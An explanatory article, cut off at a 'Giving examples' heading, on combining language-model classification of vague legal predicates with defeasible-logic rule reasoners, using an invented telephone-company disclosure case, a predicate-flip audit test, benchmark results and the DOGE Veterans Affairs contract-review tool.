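# Testing and auditing language models that decide whether a vague rule applies

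## How a language model and a set of priority rules share one decision

Some systems that decide cases under rules combine two programs. One is a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. It reads the facts of a case and answers questions such as "does this message report an imminent threat to life?" The other is a reasoner, which applies explicit rules to those answers to compute what the system must do. When two rules conflict, the reasoner follows a stated order of priority.

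Combining a language model with priority rules is meant to offset the weaknesses of each. Programmers have encoded statutes as rules since the 1980s, and a reader can follow every step from the rules to the result, but the rules can't settle whether a word like "reasonable" or "urgent" applies. Language models can handle such words, but their answers can differ from one run to the next and their workings are hard to inspect. Hude (2025), in a doctoral project on international tax law, describes both traits as at odds with the transparency that legal reasoning requires. A combined system is meant to keep the model's flexibility within a structure that people can check. Critics object that the visible rules hide the judgment that matters, because the model has already made it by the time the rules apply.

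### Predicates, vagueness and open texture

A predicate is a condition in a rule that is true or false of a case, such as "this file contains personal data" or "this message reports an imminent threat to life". Some predicates take no judgment, such as whether a date falls after 1 January 1983, which only requires comparing two numbers. A vague predicate has clear cases on both sides and, between them, borderline cases that its wording does not settle. A man standing outside a door with a knife is an imminent threat to the person inside, while a man who once said that he would have his revenge some day is probably not. If he said that he would do it on Friday, and today is Tuesday, the case is borderline. Two careful readers can agree on every fact of that case and still disagree about whether the threat is "imminent", and more facts would not necessarily help them.

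Open texture is a related but distinct property. Rules in ordinary language have it because unforeseen cases can always arise that their words do not settle. The standard illustration, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers a motor car, while bicycles and roller skates are doubtful cases. A child's electric toy car is an unforeseen case, because nobody who wrote the rule weighed the quiet of the park against the pleasure of children with such toys. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) is an essay on what legal theory and the control of AI systems have in common. It takes up Hart's general diagnosis that rule-makers do not know which facts the future will bring, and that their own aims are partly unsettled until a concrete case forces a choice.

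Careful drafting helps with vagueness more than with open texture. A rule-maker can remove most borderline cases about time by replacing "imminent" with "within 24 hours". But the rule-maker may not have thought of a wristwatch that sends an automatic alarm about its wearer's heart rhythm, and may have no view on whether a message that no person wrote "reports" anything. The field uses the term "open texture" more loosely. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (2025) counts vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract terms as open texture, and treats them all as an obstacle to processing regulations by computer.

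### Rules that can lose to other rules

Rules conflict, often by design, since drafters like to state a general rule first and list the exceptions afterwards. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language for handling this. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and a defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule defeats it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, give the form of a rule as

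$$r: a_1, \ldots, a_n \Rightarrow c$$

where $r$ is the rule's name, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are its premises and $c$ is its conclusion. The building blocks are atoms, short names for predicates such as personalData(X), where X stands for the case at hand; a minus sign in front of an atom negates it. Three operators turn an atom into a norm: [O] for obligation, [F] for prohibition and [P] for permission. A prohibition amounts to an obligation to refrain, as Neufeld (2022) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, so a rule that forbids disclosure and a rule that demands it are in direct conflict. The remaining ingredient is the superiority relation, a list of pairs in which one rule beats another. "r2 > r1" means that rule 2 prevails over rule 1 when both apply.

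To prove a conclusion, the reasoner first finds an applicable rule for it, meaning one whose premises all hold. It must then discard or defeat every rule for the opposite conclusion. It discards a rule by showing that one of its premises fails, and defeats a rule with an applicable rule that is superior to it. Two opposing rules can therefore block each other when both apply and neither is superior, in which case the reasoner derives neither conclusion.

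The version of the logic that Neufeld uses also includes strict rules, defeaters and constitutive rules. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeaters can block a conclusion without establishing one of their own, which makes them a natural way to write a permission that is an exception to a prohibition. Constitutive rules specify that one thing counts as another. In Neufeld's example from traffic law, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A machine needs the information that turning right counts as proceeding, or it will not detect the conflict, and it also needs some account of "safe". Neufeld suggests a constitutive rule under which moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe, possibly as one of many conditions. A vague predicate can be handled by defining it in advance, as this rule does, or by asking a language model whether it applies.

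### One case, worked through twice

Take an invented telephone company that uses an AI agent to hold its customers' records and to handle requests for them. The company, as the agent's operator, has given it three rules and an order of priority:

```
r1: personalData(X)     ⇒ [F] disclose(X)
r2: imminentThreat(X)   ⇒ [O] disclose(X)
r3: operatorRequest(X)  ⇒ [O] disclose(X)

r2 > r1        r1 > r3
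```

Rule 1 forbids the agent from disclosing personal data. Rule 2 requires disclosure when there is an imminent threat to life, and rule 3 requires it when the operator asks. Rule 2 overrides rule 1, and rule 1 overrides rule 3. Rules 2 and 3 don't need to be ranked against each other because both require disclosure and so never conflict.

On a Tuesday, a woman calls the company and says that one of its customers has sworn to kill his brother when the brother comes home on Friday. A shift supervisor writes up the call and, on the operator's behalf, asks the agent to send the customer's address to the police. Two of the three predicates are easy to settle, because an address is personal data and the operator has asked the agent to send it. The language model has to decide whether the third, imminentThreat(X), holds. This is the classification step, and the model's answer (yes, no or unclear)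 is the verdict.

If the verdict is yes, the reasoner tries to prove [O] disclose(X). Rule 2 applies because its one premise is now a fact. Rule 1, the only rule for the opposite conclusion, also applies, so the reasoner cannot discard it, but rule 2 defeats it because rule 2 is superior. The obligation to disclose follows, and the agent sends the address. As a check, the reasoner can try to prove [F] disclose(X) from rule 1, which would require overcoming both rule 2 and rule 3. Rule 1 beats rule 3, but no rule beats rule 2, so the attempt fails.

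Now suppose the verdict is no, while the caller, the brother, the date on which he comes home and everything else stay the same. Rule 2 has lost its premise, so the reasoner discards it. Rule 3 still applies and favours disclosure, but rule 1 also applies and defeats rule 3. Since rule 2 was the only rule superior to rule 1, the reasoner now derives a prohibition on disclosure instead of an obligation to disclose. The agent does not disclose the address, even though the operator has asked for it.

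The logic has no third branch for a verdict of "unclear". If the builder enters no fact in that case, rule 2 doesn't apply, just as when the verdict is "no", and the agent withholds the address. This default may be sensible or terrible, but either way it is a policy about doubtful threats to life, and nothing in the three rules shows that anyone chose it.

The derivation is exact and fast. Neufeld notes that the conclusions of a theory in this logic can be computed in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. The facts have to come from somewhere else. Neufeld's own system supervised an agent learning to play a version of the video game Pac-Man, and it got its facts from what Neufeld calls a simple labelling function, a procedure that lists which atoms are true in the current state of the game. Reading a ghost's position off a grid is simple, but in the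 telephone company's system the language model replaces the labelling function and has to judge whether there is an "imminent threat to life".

### Translating legal text into rules

A language model can do two jobs in such a system. It can judge facts under the rules, and it can help write the rules by translating a statute or a code of practice into formal notation. Evidence of how well it does one job doesn't show how well it does the other. Translating by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large encoding projects that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. *From Text to Structure* (2023), an early proposal for speeding up this work, had GPT-4 draft a pathway from legal criteria to legal conclusions, which a legal expert would then verify and complete.

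Horner and colleagues went further and used models to write rules in defeasible deontic logic from the complaint-handling part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, in which a single article can run to four or five pages. A model first cut the text into short snippets, splitting any list of more than two items. The researchers then used a second prompt, with step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, to turn each snippet into rules. They tried eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek for this step. They also tested giving the model all the snippets at once, training GPT-4o further on 44 snippets from other sections of the code, and using one model to name the atoms and another to write the rules.

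They graded the output with six questions. The first asks of a whole snippet whether the rules cover everything in it. The other five ask of each rule whether it is well formed, whether its meaning is right, whether it has the right operator, whether its premises are appropriate and whether its atoms have sensible names. They run in that order, and a rule that fails one automatically fails the rest. If the model produced $n$ rules from a snippet, the snippet's score comes to

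$$\text{score} = m \cdot \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{5n}$$

where $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the numbers of questions, out of five, that the individual rules pass, and $m$ is 1 if the rules are complete and 0.5 if they are not. Say a snippet yields two rules, one flawless and one with an obligation where the text grants a permission. The first rule passes all five questions. The second passes two and fails at the operator. Together they pass seven out of ten, so the score is 0.7, and it falls to 0.35 if the model has also left something out. The penalty for omissions matters because a model could otherwise score well by translating only the easy parts. In one example it listed the four situations in which a supplier may close a complaint and forgot the general ban on closing complaints to which they were exceptions.

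The team also compared the rules with an existing expert encoding of the same sections, which by their count contains 52 rules. After one round of further training, GPT-4o wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both premises and conclusion. OpenAI's o3 also matched 36 without that training, but wrote 57 rules in total. Even the best runs therefore missed about three in ten of the expert's rules. Every operator was correct in all the runs in this comparison, but the models were bad at naming things consistently. Where the expert wrote resolvable15Days(X) throughout, they wrote resolveIn15Days(X) in one snippet and resolvedBy15Days(X) in another, and a reasoner treats those as unrelated predicates. When a clause referred to other clauses, the models wrote a rule whose premises nothing else in the rule set could satisfy.

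These figures come from 22 snippets of one code and from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would score. They may also be somewhat harsh, since the comparison counts a justified extra rule as an error. Whatever the quality of the model, one that departs from an expert's encoding is not always wrong, because experts interpret the same law differently. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. The coders agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when two rules only had to have the same meaning to count as a match. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

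One of the worked examples in the prompt resembles the telephone company's problem. It uses a clause that bars certain suppliers from disclosing personal information about a complaint unless disclosure is required to manage the complaint with the industry ombudsman or the consumer expressly consents. The model answer has three rules: an obligation not to disclose, an obligation to disclose when the ombudsman requests it, and a permission to disclose with consent. The second rule already involves some interpretation, because it turns an exception to a ban into a duty. The answer also has no superiority relation, so when a case meets the premises of the first two rules, each blocks the other and the reasoner derives nothing. Horner and colleagues left superiority out because it seldom came up in their material, and they list it as future work. The telephone company needs it, because without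 the two priorities in its rule set, the agent would have no answer in either version of Tuesday's case.

Translation also leaves vague words undefined. The prompt tells the model to break compound atoms into smaller ones, for example by writing complaint(X), urgent(X) instead of urgentComplaint(X). This makes the rule tidier, but it still does not determine which complaints are urgent, so a person or program has to decide for each one.

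### Judging the facts under the rules

A lawyer can take a week to correct a translation, because it is done once, before there is any case to decide. The second job, giving verdicts on facts, comes up in every case, and an agent may act on a verdict within seconds, without human review.

Earlier systems did not leave this decision to the machine. The best known is the program that Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules in the programming language Prolog, without expert legal help. The program worked backwards from a question such as "is Peter a British citizen?" to the conditions for citizenship, and from those to further conditions, until it reached ones that the Act does not define. If these were concrete, such as when Peter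 was born or who his father is, the program looked up the answer in stored data, computed it, or asked the user. Some conditions required an expert, such as whether a person had had the right of abode under an earlier immigration law.

The Act also contains vague phrases that Sergot and colleagues expected to cause trouble, such as "being of good character" and "having sufficient knowledge of English". Their program assumed that such a condition held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They considered this simpler than using rules of thumb drawn from past cases, which would have reduced the phrases to concrete conditions without covering every case. They also used an added condition to handle ministerial discretion. Where the Act lets the Secretary of State relax a time limit, they wrote one rule for the standard case and another that applies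 if the Secretary of State has decided to relax the limit.

Later accounts are a little less clear about this. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a commentary by a research project on law and computing, describes the vague concepts as conditions that the user confirms, and objects that only courts and tribunals can settle their meaning with authority. In the original design, the program could leave the question of character open and return an answer that was conditional on it. The wording made clear that a person still had to settle the question. The objection still applies to whoever then removes the condition.

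This was workable in the 1986 setting for two reasons. The vague phrases in the Nationality Act appear only at the lowest level of detail, with citizenship depending mostly on plain matters such as dates and places of birth, and a person read the output. The telephone company has neither advantage. Its vague predicate is the only premise of its most powerful rule, and its agent must decide now whether to send the address, so it can't act on an answer like "disclose the address, if the threat is imminent".

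In the Dallma framework, a language model can answer the open question. Hannes Westermann's *Dallma* (2024) presents the framework as a way for legal experts to build their own tools for filling in forms, giving legal information or working through a legal argument. The expert writes a template of fixed text and logical rules. When the tool runs, a user or a language model supplies the information the rules need. A later account, *A Demonstration of a Semi-Structured Legal Reasoning Framework* (2026), says that expert systems do well with legal criteria and the connections between them, while language models offer "significant potential" for deciding whether an open-textured, or vague, term applies.

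The same account claims that the approach reduces the risk of hallucination (fluent but false output). This is plausible for the part of the work that the template takes over, because a model that only answers whether a threat is imminent cannot invent a fourth rule or reverse the priorities. But the template does not improve the model's answer about imminence. If the model gets Tuesday's case wrong, the reasoner will validly derive the wrong outcome from that mistake.

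Hude draws on legal theory to justify giving the model this role. Hart held that rules settle ordinary cases and that judges exercise discretion in hard ones, where the rules don't determine an answer. In Hude's proposed framework, symbolic rules likewise provide the structure and a neural model exercises the discretion. Caputo also regards language models as closely analogous to judges. The analogy is weakest after the decision. In Caputo's sketch of adjudication, a judge gives reasons, and the case becomes a precedent that constrains the next court. A ruling that a threat for Friday counts as imminent on Tuesday would thus narrow the range of borderline cases for later courts. A language model's verdict doesn't affect its later decisions unless the builder stores it and supplies it again.

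## Finding the classifications that decide the outcome

Suppose the telephone company's agent sends the address to the police on Tuesday, and the customer later asks why. The reasoner can print its proof:

```
1. imminentThreat(X)    fact
2. personalData(X)      fact
3. r2 applies           from 1
4. r1 applies           from 2
5. r2 defeats r1        r2 > r1
6. [O] disclose(X)      from 3 and 5
```

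Anyone who accepts the company's rules has to accept lines 3 to 6. The customer will want to argue about line 1, where the proof contains only the word "fact". The critics' argument against combined systems starts from this gap. It has four premises:

1. The priority rules are deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same outcome.
2. Once the facts are in place, the outcome follows without any further choice.
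3. Whether a vague predicate holds is not a given fact. Someone or something has to judge it, and here the language model does.
4. The printed proof lists that judgment as a bare premise, in the same form as a fact that nobody disputes.

The critics conclude that the proof looks complete although its decisive step has no explanation.

The first two premises are true of the reasoner by design, and the third follows from what it means for a predicate to be vague. The printout confirms the fourth, since lines 1 and 2 look alike even though line 1 took a good deal of judgment and line 2 took almost none. But the premises don't establish that the unexplained step decided the outcome. In some cases, which a builder can identify, the agent would have done the same thing whatever the model had answered about the threat, and the critics' objection has little force there.

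Researchers are building systems that fit the critics' description. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) presents one for the part of Dutch insolvency law that determines whether a contested transaction can be undone. Its symbolic model treats the law's open-textured terms as true-or-false inputs, and neural routines set their values using past cases. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on online hate speech, the law's conditions are arranged in a logical structure, and a language model judges the ones that need interpretation. Experts give the model a short, curated set of materials for each condition and update those materials when a new precedent clarifies, for example, the threshold for disturbing the "public peace". This partly answers the critics, because a reader can at least inspect the materials the model was given.

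*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) makes a larger claim for an agent architecture that works out which actions are justified by using reasons that can defeat one another. According to the paper, such reasons enable "transparent moral justification". A reason here is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The derivation from reasons to justified actions may well be transparent, but it can begin only after something has established that those facts are present.

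### The flip test

A predicate is pivotal in a case if changing it, with all else fixed, would change the outcome. For each predicate in a case, the builder flips its truth value, reruns the rules, records whether the outcome changes, and then restores the original value. A case with ten predicates needs ten extra runs of the reasoner and no calls to the language model, so the test takes little compute and its result is exact.

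Running the test on every possible combination of predicates shows how the rule set behaves in general. The telephone company has three predicates, which make eight combinations. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 requests in a month match each combination, using invented numbers.

| Imminent threat | Personal data | Operator asks | Outcome | Pivotal predicates | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
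| yes | yes | yes | must disclose | threat | 12 |
| yes | yes | no | must disclose | threat | 8 |
| yes | no | yes | must disclose | none | 0 |
| yes | no | no | must disclose | threat | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | must not disclose | threat, personal data | 500 |
| no | yes | no | must not disclose | threat, personal data | 380 |
| no | no | yes | must disclose | personal data, operator | 80 |
| no | no | no | no conclusion | all three | 20 |

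For each predicate, the other two can take four combinations of values. "Imminent threat" is pivotal in three of the four, "personal data" in two and "operator asks" in one. In general, for a rule set with $n$ yes-or-no predicates, the share for predicate $i$ is

$$\text{share}(i) = \frac{\text{number of settings } z \text{ with } f(z, i\text{ true}) \neq f(z, i\text{ false})}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

where $z$ is a setting of all the other predicates and $f$ is the outcome that the rules produce. Political scientists use the same count, with voters in place of predicates, as the Banzhaf measure of voting power. The number of combinations doubles with each new predicate, but 14 predicates still give only 16,384 of them, which is little work for a fast reasoner.

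The result depends on what the builder counts as an outcome. The figures above treat "no conclusion" as different from "must not disclose". If the agent sends nothing unless it is obliged to, and the builder only cares whether the record is sent, the two count as the same outcome. The share for "personal data" then drops to one in four, and the other two shares don't change.

"Imminent threat" has the largest share because it is the only premise of rule 2, and no rule beats rule 2. In the half of all combinations where there is a threat, the agent must disclose and the other predicates make no difference. The threat makes no difference only when the lower rules would have required disclosure anyway, which requires that the record is not personal and the operator asks for it.

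The trigger of the top-ranked rule doesn't always matter most. Suppose the company ranked rule 3 above rule 1, so that an operator's request overrode the protection of personal data. The lower rules would then require disclosure more often on their own, and "imminent threat" and "operator asks" would each be pivotal in two combinations out of four. Or suppose rule 2 had a second premise, that the agent has verified the caller's identity. Each of the four predicates would then have to be checked against eight settings of the other three. The threat would be pivotal in only three of the eight, because it makes no difference when the caller is unverified, while "personal data" would be pivotal in six.

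Counting combinations also treats them as equally common. In the company's month of 1,000 requests, "personal data" is pivotal in 980, "imminent threat" in 920 and "operator asks" in 100. "Personal data" now ranks above "imminent threat" instead of below it, because real threats are rare and "personal data" is pivotal whenever there is no threat.

Even the weighted figures overstate the problem, since most of those 920 requests have nothing to do with threats. If the marketing department wants a list of addresses, a verdict that someone's life was in danger would change the outcome, but a reliable model would not give that verdict. So the company also needs to know which verdicts are open to doubt. Suppose its staff reread the month's requests and mark every verdict that a careful person might have given differently. They find 40 about the threat and 5 about personal data, all in requests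 where the predicate is pivotal. The critics' argument applies fully to those 45 requests, and the threat accounts for nearly nine in ten of them. The same kind of count can help decide which cases a person should see.

The flip test can miss errors that come in pairs. In the third row of the table, the model has found a threat and no personal data, and the operator has asked for the record. Two rules independently require disclosure, so no single flip changes the outcome. But if both of the model's verdicts are wrong, the rules forbid disclosure. Both could plausibly be wrong together when one model bases them on the same misread message. A builder worried about such errors can flip predicates two at a time.

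The test also assumes that the rules compute the outcome, which is not true of every system that combines a language model with a logic program. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model picks the relevant guidelines, extracts the facts and writes the defeasible rules. The reasoner discards whatever does not compile and runs queries on the rest. The model then receives the surviving program, the query results and a summary of the case, and gives the final answer itself. The critics' second premise therefore fails, because the outcome does not follow from the facts and the rules. Flipping a fact and rerunning the reasoner would show how what the reasoner gives the model changes, but the builder would have to call the model again to see whether the decision changes.

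### When applying the rules is the hard part

If the model's judgment settles everything that matters, the company should be able to drop the explicit rules, give the model the text of the rules and the facts, and ask for the outcome directly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested how well eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI do this, though not every model was tested on every area. The researchers wrote 225 scenarios in four areas: two requirements for British citizenship, a made-up statute on certifying spacecraft crew, and a construction insurance policy modelled on London market wordings. The models received the full text of the rules and the facts as a list of values, such as an age or a number of flight hours. The researchers ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer.

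The leading models had no trouble with simple alternatives. On the English-language requirement, which an applicant can meet by several routes, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got all 43 scenarios right. The difficulties began with exceptions to exceptions. The spacecraft statute requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. It exempts anyone aged 60 or over, withdraws that exemption for orbital missions, and exempts anyone with 1,000 hours regardless of age or mission. An applicant therefore passes this part of the test if

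$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D$$

where $A$ means having the hours and the licence, $B$ being 60 or over, $C$ flying an orbital mission and $D$ having 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence passes through $D$. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs.

In March 2026 Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers then ran each of the seven failures ten more times, and the model gave no correct answer in 70 trials, so taking a majority vote over more runs would not have helped. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four, but it also led the model to wrongly accept 20 applicants, and its score dropped to 44 out of 68.

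Vagueness can't explain any of these errors, because deciding whether someone has 1,000 flight hours takes no judgment. The models had all the facts and combined them wrongly. This is a good reason not to dismiss explicit rules as adding nothing to the model's verdict. It also weakens the critics' case. If the company dropped its rules and let the model decide everything, the judgment about the threat would be just as unexplained, and the agent could also get the priorities wrong.

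The current size of this advantage is unclear. When Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April, Opus 4.6, under the same model name and with the same prompt, got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tested, made no mistakes on the spacecraft scenarios or on an enlarged insurance set. They then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. Three of the four model configurations they tried got one or two wrong, and the fourth, GPT-5.4 set to reason briefly before answering, got them all right. Later models may well do better.

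The rule engine in the comparison belongs to Aethis, the company all three researchers work for. Its perfect score means less than it seems to, because the benchmark measures agreement with formal rules that the researchers wrote, and the engine runs those same rules. They also designed 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. The engine's more durable advantage is that it will give the same answer next month, but this consistency covers only the rules. If a system uses a language model to decide whether a threat is imminent, which is the step the critics object to, its answers can still change when that model is changed without notice.

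A second experiment in *Confidently Wrong* is closer to the telephone company's design. The researchers took nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, and had a language model turn each text into values, to which the engine then applied rules. One task was to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, which depends on several conditions. Sonnet 4.6 got 45 of 47 cases right with the engine and 35 without it. Part of the gap may be due to the researchers having refined their guidance for this task on a set that included the test cases.

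The gap mostly closed on six tasks that Simpson and colleagues drew at random, which mainly require a single judgment about a text. The engine's pipeline got 105 of 110 right on whether a contract clause provides for liquidated damages, and Sonnet alone got 107. Over all six tasks together, the engine's lead over each of the two Claude models was too small to be statistically significant. (It beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin, but largely because the prompt's format hurt that model's performance.) Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in the engine, but they concede the critics' point that on such tasks it just passes on the model's yes or no through a one-clause rule, so its accuracy on borderline cases is the model's accuracy. The engine adds a great deal when a decision depends on how several conditions combine, but almost nothing to the verdict on each condition. Rule 2 is a one-clause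 rule.

### Choosing the wrong rule

The dangerous mistake can equally be a wrong rule, though the critics also assume it is a wrong verdict on the facts. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks from US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task includes the relevant legal text and the facts of a case, and a model can answer directly or write a Prolog program, which a solver then runs. Even the strongest models did poorly on the hard tasks, where the best accuracy on calculating tax was 44.4%, by OpenAI's o3.

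To find out why, the researchers took the hard cases in which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt, and compared the models' programs with correct ones. In housing law, between 93.5% and 96.8% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule, depending on whether the prompt included worked examples. The rest were programming mistakes, and none came from wrong facts. In immigration appeals, wrong rules caused 43% of errors with examples and 77% without. In the tax calculations, wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, caused 42% to 52% of errors, and wrong rules caused about a third. Most errors in the baggage tasks were in arithmetic.

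These percentages don't show how often a model picks the wrong rule in ordinary use, because they leave out every case that a model got right even once. The housing tasks also gave the models little opportunity to misread facts, because the average case description is only 23 tokens long, or about a sentence. Dou and colleagues count misinterpreted eligibility criteria as rule errors, so a model's misunderstanding of a vague condition in a statute could be counted as one. Some of the apparent evidence against the critics may therefore be examples of the problem they describe.

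The finding still matters to a builder, who can extend the flip test to rules and priorities. Instead of flipping a predicate, the builder deletes a rule or reverses a priority and reruns the cases. Suppose the person who encoded the company's policy had accidentally written r3 > r1 instead of r1 > r3. The agent would then disclose personal data whenever the operator asked. In the invented month, that mistake would reverse the outcome of 500 requests, while the verdict on the threat is open to doubt in 40.

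A single wrong priority can do far more damage than a model that has trouble with borderline threats, but it is also much easier to catch. The mistake is one line of text that stays the same in every case, so a lawyer can find it before the agent handles its first request. Nobody had that chance in *DEONTICBENCH*, because the language models wrote new rules for every task. A wrong verdict on a particular call is harder to catch in advance because the model doesn't make it until the call comes in. The critics are right that people can inspect the visible rules, but wrong to treat those rules as the safe part of the system.

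### Checking the structure and leaving the judgment open

Defenders of combined systems can concede that the verdict is unexplained but still point out that people can tell where it was made. A language model that decides the whole case in one step could make a mistake about the threat, the status of the record or the order of priority, and its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. In the combined system, the customer who objects to the disclosure can see that the outcome depended on line 1. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define an auditable system partly as one in which a reviewer can identify exactly where the system made a judgment that the reviewer may want to contest.

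They also argue that formal checking can help even where the law is open-textured. In their proposal, a language model translates the law into a formal language, and a small, separate program, the kernel, checks the result. The kernel can guarantee that an answer about a matter such as a filing deadline follows from the formalized rules, but on matters of judgment it can only verify the structure of the argument.

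The example is the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between the states. When a law rests on an activity's substantial effect on that commerce, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Lopez* raises five questions, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too attenuated. The model must answer each with "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The kernel checks that the model has addressed all five in the right order and that its answers are consistent. For instance, if the activity isn't economic, the later factors cannot justify the law. The model must still decide whether an activity such as growing a plant at home is economic.

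A structural check like this could help the telephone company. Its present rules treat an "unclear" verdict as a "no" without flagging it. The check could stop the agent from withholding anything until it has a definite answer about the threat, which would remove a real danger without settling any borderline cases.

The guarantee is limited in ways that Heydari and Leowald mostly acknowledge. The kernel cannot check whether a premise is true, and if the formalization gets the law wrong, it will verify a wrong conclusion. The order in which the five questions count is also an interpretation of the case law that somebody has to defend. The kernel can require a written justification for line 1 of the proof but cannot check whether the justification is good, so a reader would have no more assurance that the line was correct. Heydari and Leowald also say that they have not benchmarked their proposal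 against other legal AI systems.

They are more ambitious about the future, and expect the range of cases that need fresh judgment to shrink as courts decide more borderline ones. They use the philosopher John Horty's account, in which precedents rank reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under a park's ban because the danger its motor and speed pose to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then also call a motorized scooter with the same dangerous speed a vehicle. If the next case involves an ambulance, the court can decide either way, because there is a new reason that no court has yet weighed.

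If this works, the critics' third premise holds for fewer and fewer cases, because earlier decisions settle whether the predicate applies. But someone still has to judge whether the scooter is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and "dangerous" is at least as vague as "vehicle". Precedent replaces a broad question with a narrower one. This helps because people may agree more readily on the narrower question, but it does not make the answer a given fact. The telephone company would also have to start collecting precedents.

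The argument therefore holds only for cases like Tuesday's, where a vague predicate is both pivotal and open to doubt. It doesn't apply where the disputed predicate is not pivotal, and it isn't a sound argument against explicit rules, which handle steps that models have been shown to get wrong. Even with the proof, the outcome in cases like Tuesday's is only as well supported as the model's verdict. If the model is right about 85 in every 100 such threats and everything else is in order, the agent will do the right thing in 85 of them, however rigorous lines 3 to 6 are. The company can at least avoid implying otherwise by changing the label on line 1 of the printout from "fact" to "verdict of the language model", but it has to test the verdicts to find out whether the figure is 85 or 60.

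## Writing the question the model is asked

Before the telephone company can test its model's verdicts, someone has to write the question the model will answer. The reasoner uses only the name imminentThreat(X), which is not enough text for the model to judge a call. The shortest version would be "Does this call report an imminent threat to life?" followed by a record of the call. The builder can stop there, or add a definition, examples, limits on which facts count and instructions for doubtful cases. Any of these can change verdicts, so whoever writes the question also sets part of the company's policy.

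A US government project from 2025 got almost every one of these choices wrong. In March, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group in the Trump administration, to help the Department of Veterans Affairs find contracts to cancel. The department runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained his code and reported in June that he had finished a first version of his program on his second day. The program used OpenAI's language models, which labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", Lavingia's word for contracts the department could do without.

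GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, a journalism network's account of the investigation, describes how the models had to rank contracts by their distance from patients. Contracts for "direct patient care", such as bedside nursing, were at level 0 and safe from cancellation. Contracts for consultants whose work the department could not do itself were at the next level. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were candidates for cancellation.

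### Defining the term or leaving it open

Lavingia's ranking depended on the phrase "direct patient care", which his prompt (the instructions given to the model) did not define adequately. The models still relied on it, and ProPublica found some form of the phrase in nearly every justification they gave. They marked several contracts for office internet services as munchable, one of them because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That description is arguably true, but hospitals still need internet service. The prompt's opening lines, as quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, exempted healthcare IT infrastructure only if it was "directly supporting patient care", so the exception depended on the same undefined words as the rule.

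Leaving a term open is sometimes sensible. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers do it to win the votes of people who read the same words differently, and to leave room for circumstances nobody can predict. For example, an undefined "imminent threat" could cover a wristwatch reporting that its wearer's heart is failing, which a careful definition might exclude by accident. They add that open terms can work in law because courts and agencies correct bad readings, but AI systems mostly lack anything comparable. If the telephone company leaves "imminent" open, the model's training determines where it draws the line, and the company cannot tell a customer where that is.

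A tight definition, such as "within 24 hours", can defeat the purpose of its rule in clear cases as well as doubtful ones. The company wrote rule 2 to save lives. But if a man announces on Tuesday that he will kill a named person on Friday, the answer under this definition is clearly no, and the agent would withhold his address.

The company could instead define the term by its purpose. Suppose the police can also get an address through a court order, which takes two to four days. A threat might then count as imminent if waiting for a court order would probably leave the police too little time to prevent the harm. "Probably" and "too little time" are also vague, and Tuesday's case is still borderline under this definition. But the definition is an improvement, because the company can find out how long courts take, while research can't settle how soon "imminent" is.

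Lavingia's prompt took the same approach with less success. One passage describes direct patient care in some detail, but it relies on terms such as "critical" medical equipment and "proven efficacy", which ProPublica notes the models had to interpret themselves. A model without information about how a hospital runs can't tell which equipment is critical, just as it can't tell which care is direct. Lavingia also asked the models whether prices were "reasonable" without giving them any information on what the government normally pays.

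### Giving examples

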